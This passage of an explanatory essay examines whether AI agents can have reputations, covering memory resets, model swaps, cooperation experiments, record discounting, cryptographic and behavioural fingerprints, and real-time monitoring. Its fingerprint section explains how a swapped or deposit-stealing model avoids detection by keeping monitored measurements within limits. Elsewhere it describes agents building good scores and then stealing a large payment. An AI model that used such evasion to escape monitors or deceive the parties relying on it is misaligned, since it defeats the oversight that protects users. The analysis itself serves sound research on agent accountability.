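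The memory is detachable because a model's weights stay fixed while it works. Anything it learns during that time goes into a separate store, which the operator can wipe and an attacker can poison. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a "virtual jail". If someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished, it may produce remorseful text, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. An operator can also replace a punished agent with an identical copy in seconds.

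Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. The score is attached to the person's name, whichever personality took out the loan. Legal scholars have proposed treating each personality as a separate person, treating the personalities as symptoms, or holding the body responsible, but courts have not settled on any of these approaches. Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case because agents have no shared body.

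The third legal approach does have a counterpart for agents. An operator keeps its bank account and its customers while its agents change, so others can hold it responsible without deciding whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's. The operator also usually chooses the changes and can announce them, whereas a patient does not choose to switch personalities.

### Prediction without punishment

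The eight conditions combine two uses of reputation. A record can help others predict an agent's conduct, and the threat of a bad record can improve that conduct. Reviews of a washing machine serve the first use. They help buyers predict how the next machine will work because the factory makes it in the same way, even though the threat of a bad review has no effect on the machine itself.

An agent whose configuration stays fixed can have a useful record even if its answers vary. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out that a language model may answer the same query differently each time. That makes a single booking hard to predict, but a hotel can still estimate how many bookings in 500 will go wrong. Hu and colleagues themselves call reputation "degraded" when it is used as a statistical forecast, and impossible only when it is used to judge an agent's commitments.

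An agent's record still predicts only how it will behave on similar work. An agent could complete thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours, earn an excellent score and then steal one large payment. Keeping its configuration fixed does not prevent this, because the same configuration may behave differently when large sums are involved.

It is also hard to say what has to stay fixed. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) loaded the same persona, memory and rules onto different models. Every model's self-reports described full compliance with the rules, but the models' decisions under pressure differed. The same change in circumstances greatly increased compliance in one model and had almost no effect in the other two.

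An agent's memories can affect its behavior more than its persona prompt does. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated community in which researchers gave one agent another's memories and conversation history but left its persona prompt unchanged. Over the next 24 simulated hours, it behaved like the agent whose memories it had received. One of the two agents had already fallen silent, and an agent that received its memories also took no actions.

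A small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026) had a similar result. It replaced an agent's cautious self-description with a decisive one, let the agent accumulate memories, and then restored the original text. The agent did not return to its earlier behaviour. A rating service that tracked only the model and the instructions would therefore miss memory, an important cause of change. But memory can also make an agent more consistent, as long as the operator keeps it.

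### Who has to feel the penalty

A penalty can deter misconduct without hurting the agent if it falls on someone who can change the agent. If hotels stop accepting an agent after 20 bad bookings, its operator loses revenue and has a reason to repair it. The operator can also lose a deposit. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but they classify this as economic regulation rather than reputation.

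They answer the comparison with companies, which have reputations but no bodies, by arguing that a company's reputation works because shareholders lose money, employees lose jobs and executives face prosecution. That argument also supports rating agents, as long as an agent's bad record costs its operator money.

Hu and colleagues have a stronger reply to the proposal to hold operators accountable. They distinguish three levels. At the first, an identifiable company runs the agent and can bear the consequences. At the second, agents delegate to other agents until the responsible human barely understands or controls what happens. At the third, nobody is responsible, for instance because the owner abandoned an agent that is still running or because the agent pays for its own servers. They expect more agents to reach the second and third levels.

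Hotels can refuse agents that have no verified principal, but those agents can still operate elsewhere on the internet. When a task is delegated through a chain of companies, delegation records can show which company made a mistake, but only if every company in the chain keeps them.

Hu and colleagues also argue that better models alone would not solve the problem. Safer training may stabilise an agent's persona, but operators could still swap its parts, wipe its memory and copy it. Models that keep learning after release might remember a penalty, but their behaviour would also drift more. To the objection that human identity is fluid too, they reply that nobody can copy a person at will or reset one to an earlier state.

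They overstate one piece of evidence by writing that Friedman and Resnick proved cooperation collapses when names are free. In that model, newcomer dues preserve most of the cooperation.

### How agents respond to a visible record

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language-model agents act differently when others can see what they did. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, telling the model either that future opponents would see its choice or that the choice was anonymous. Visibility raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and by 3.9 points among ordinary instruction-tuned models. There were 1,000 trials for each type.

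The opponent's reputation mattered more. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. When their choices were anonymous, however, the reasoning models sometimes cheated opponents with a perfect score more than those with slightly lower scores.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of ten over ten rounds. Each agent decided how much of its money to put into a common pool, which the researchers tripled and divided equally. In half of the 108 sessions, the agents saw what each member had contributed, and in the other half they saw only the group's average. Contributions fell by about 3.1 percentage points per round in the baseline condition, and showing individual contributions offset that decline almost exactly.

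Most agents reverted to self-interest when they were moved from their original group to one with nine strangers with no contribution history. GPT-4.1 was especially sensitive to its audience. It usually contributed opportunistically, but it gave more than it predicted the others would give when contributions were public and a fifth of the group always gave everything.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. In its game, a donor can give up c points to give a recipient a larger number, b. No pair meets twice, and each donor is a recipient in the next round. If refusing would mean receiving no gift next round, the donor does at least as well by giving as long as γb is at least c, where γ is the value of a point next round compared with a point now. For example, if the donor gives up 1 point and the recipient gets 5, γ has to be at least 0.2.

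The four reasoning models never gave when agents had no way to share information. When recipients could post public comments about donors, these models gave 69% to 100% of the time. Public comments also raised the rate of giving among four chat models, from 0–36% to 60–99%. If the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with public comments, as game theory predicts. The agents also gave less to a player who never gave. With most models, two cheats who praised each other and slandered everyone else earned less than the honest agents.

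Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found a much weaker effect. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games and put the results on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 100, where everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| One round with no record | 7 |
| New partners each round, with a record of each partner's recent choices | 32 |
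| The same, with the histories of earlier partners too | 23 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70 |
| Binding contracts with payments | 80 |

More information about reputation made the result worse. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with those who had no history, so a good record was no advantage over a new name. Contracts and mediators, which constrain the players before they act, worked much better.

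These agents responded to consequences without any change to their weights, because the prompt described the consequences and included an instruction to care about their points. An operator can remove that incentive by leaving out either the description or the instruction. None of the four experiments changed the model behind a name partway through, so they do not test how a record should carry over after such a change.

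### 500 bookings and a new model

Suppose an agent has completed 500 bookings, 495 good and five bad. A hotel begins by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which amounts to adding one to each count. With a = 496 and b = 6, it estimates the agent's success rate and the standard deviation of that estimate as

a/(a + b) = 0.988 and √(ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1))) = 0.005.

The operator then installs a new model. If the hotel decides that each old booking is worth a tenth of a new one, it counts 49.5 good bookings and 0.5 bad ones, so a is 50.5 and b is 1.5. The estimate falls only to 0.971, but the standard deviation rises to 0.023. If the hotel waives deposits only when the estimate minus two standard deviations is above 0.95, the agent no longer qualifies, because that figure falls from 0.978 to 0.925.

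The share that carries over also determines how quickly the hotel notices a worse model. The table shows its estimate of the success rate immediately after the change and after 100 more bookings:

| Share carried over | Immediately | If 90 of 100 go well | If 99 of 100 go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.988 |
| A tenth | 0.971 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| None | 0.500 | 0.892 | 0.980 |

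If an agent keeps its whole record when its model changes, a new model that fails one booking in ten still appears to succeed 97% of the time. Discounting the old record leaves a good new model at little disadvantage after 100 bookings, but starting with no record makes it hard to win the first customers.

Operators should not choose how much of an agent's record carries over after a change, because they would want to keep good records and drop bad ones. If every change reset the record, an operator with 100 complaints could clear them by altering one word of the agent's instructions, without changing its name. Complaints should therefore remain visible under the operator's name, even if they count for less in predicting how the new model will behave.

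Each hotel could choose its own share if the register showed when the model changed and which ratings came before. Most hotels would probably leave the calculation to a rating service. The service could compare agents before and after similar changes, but Kang and colleagues found that continuity depends on the pair of models, so no single share suits every upgrade. They recommend testing the agent's behavior each time its model changes. An independent tester would have to choose the tasks, since the operator could pick easy ones. Using invented bookings would avoid exposing real customers.

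A new memory can also count as a change. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, want agents to keep memories, skills and relationships for months or years, so that others can rely on their track records. A rule that reset such an agent's track record whenever its memory changed would erase its reputation after almost every task.

### Fingerprints of code and behaviour

A discount requires someone to notice the change, and an operator may have reason to hide it. Zhang and colleagues propose an identifier made by hashing the agent's program, its configuration, the responsible user's identity and a random number. With each update, the operator signs a new entry that includes a hash of the previous one. Others can then see that the agent changed and follow its versions without seeing the code or the user's name. An auditor can retrieve the stored details in a dispute.

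The agent can also prove that it ran the registered version. In tests with small amounts of data, producing a proof took roughly 40 to 50 seconds and checking it about 70 milliseconds. With 16 kilobytes of data, producing one took about three minutes. The design therefore requires a proof when the agent starts, periodic audits while it runs, and a detailed proof of a particular interaction only in a dispute.

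A hash shows that something changed but not how much the change matters, because correcting a spelling mistake and replacing the whole model both produce an unrelated hash. An operator that rents its model from another company would also usually need that supplier to certify which weights the supplier ran.

The ABCD framework in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines an algorithmic fingerprint, a behavioural fingerprint, a cryptographic key and a record of delegation from a human owner. The algorithmic fingerprint is a hash of the registered model. The model's weights are secret, so outsiders can't check the hash against the running model. Instead, they look for changes in behavioural measurements such as response time and the share of requests the agent refuses.

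In the paper's example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if the response time differs from 200 by more than three standard deviations (45 milliseconds), so a reading of 280 would trigger it.

The paper proves that the system detects a swapped model if the swap moves at least one monitored measurement past its limit. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is an assumption about behaviour, not a cryptographic result. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping every measurement within its limits. For example, a model that steals deposits would pass a test of response times if it responded at the usual speed.

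Monitoring more measurements of an agent makes changes harder to hide but also increases false alarms. If 20 independent measurements vary normally, and the limit for each is three standard deviations from its mean, about 5% of checks would flag an unchanged agent. Publishing the measurements can also reveal a trading agent's strategy to its competitors.

A second theorem, on "Sybil and impersonation resistance", proves only that an attacker without an agent's key can't pose as that agent, assuming that nobody can forge signatures and no two agents share an identifier. The attacker can still register 1,000 agents of its own, and the framework relies on registration fees to discourage this. The framework also doesn't force anyone to pay compensation. The delegation record can show which owner is liable, but victims need a deposit or a court to recover their money.

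### Constraints before the act

Hu and colleagues write that "Agents should not be trusted—they should be watched." They propose to bind each identifier to a configuration, monitor the agent's actions in real time, and automatically restrict or stop an agent that departs from its declared behaviour. A rule requiring the traveller's confirmation to book more than two rooms would have prevented the twelve-room booking on the first attempt, while a bad rating could only have warned the next hotel.

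Such rules work for harms that someone can describe in advance. But a traveller still needs a record to learn which of two permitted agents finds better hotels, and a hotel needs one to learn which agent cancels less often. Hu and colleagues' own proposal also resets an agent's reputation whenever its configuration changes, which would be pointless if people could learn nothing useful about a fixed configuration from its record. They leave open how large a change should trigger the reset.

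Monitoring also reduces privacy. Hu and colleagues reply that agents have no privacy interests of their own, and that monitors would check compliance rather than the content of people's conversations. But a monitor can't tell whether an agent booked the right flight without knowing what the traveller asked for, and giving the agent a new name for every booking doesn't hide the request from the monitor.
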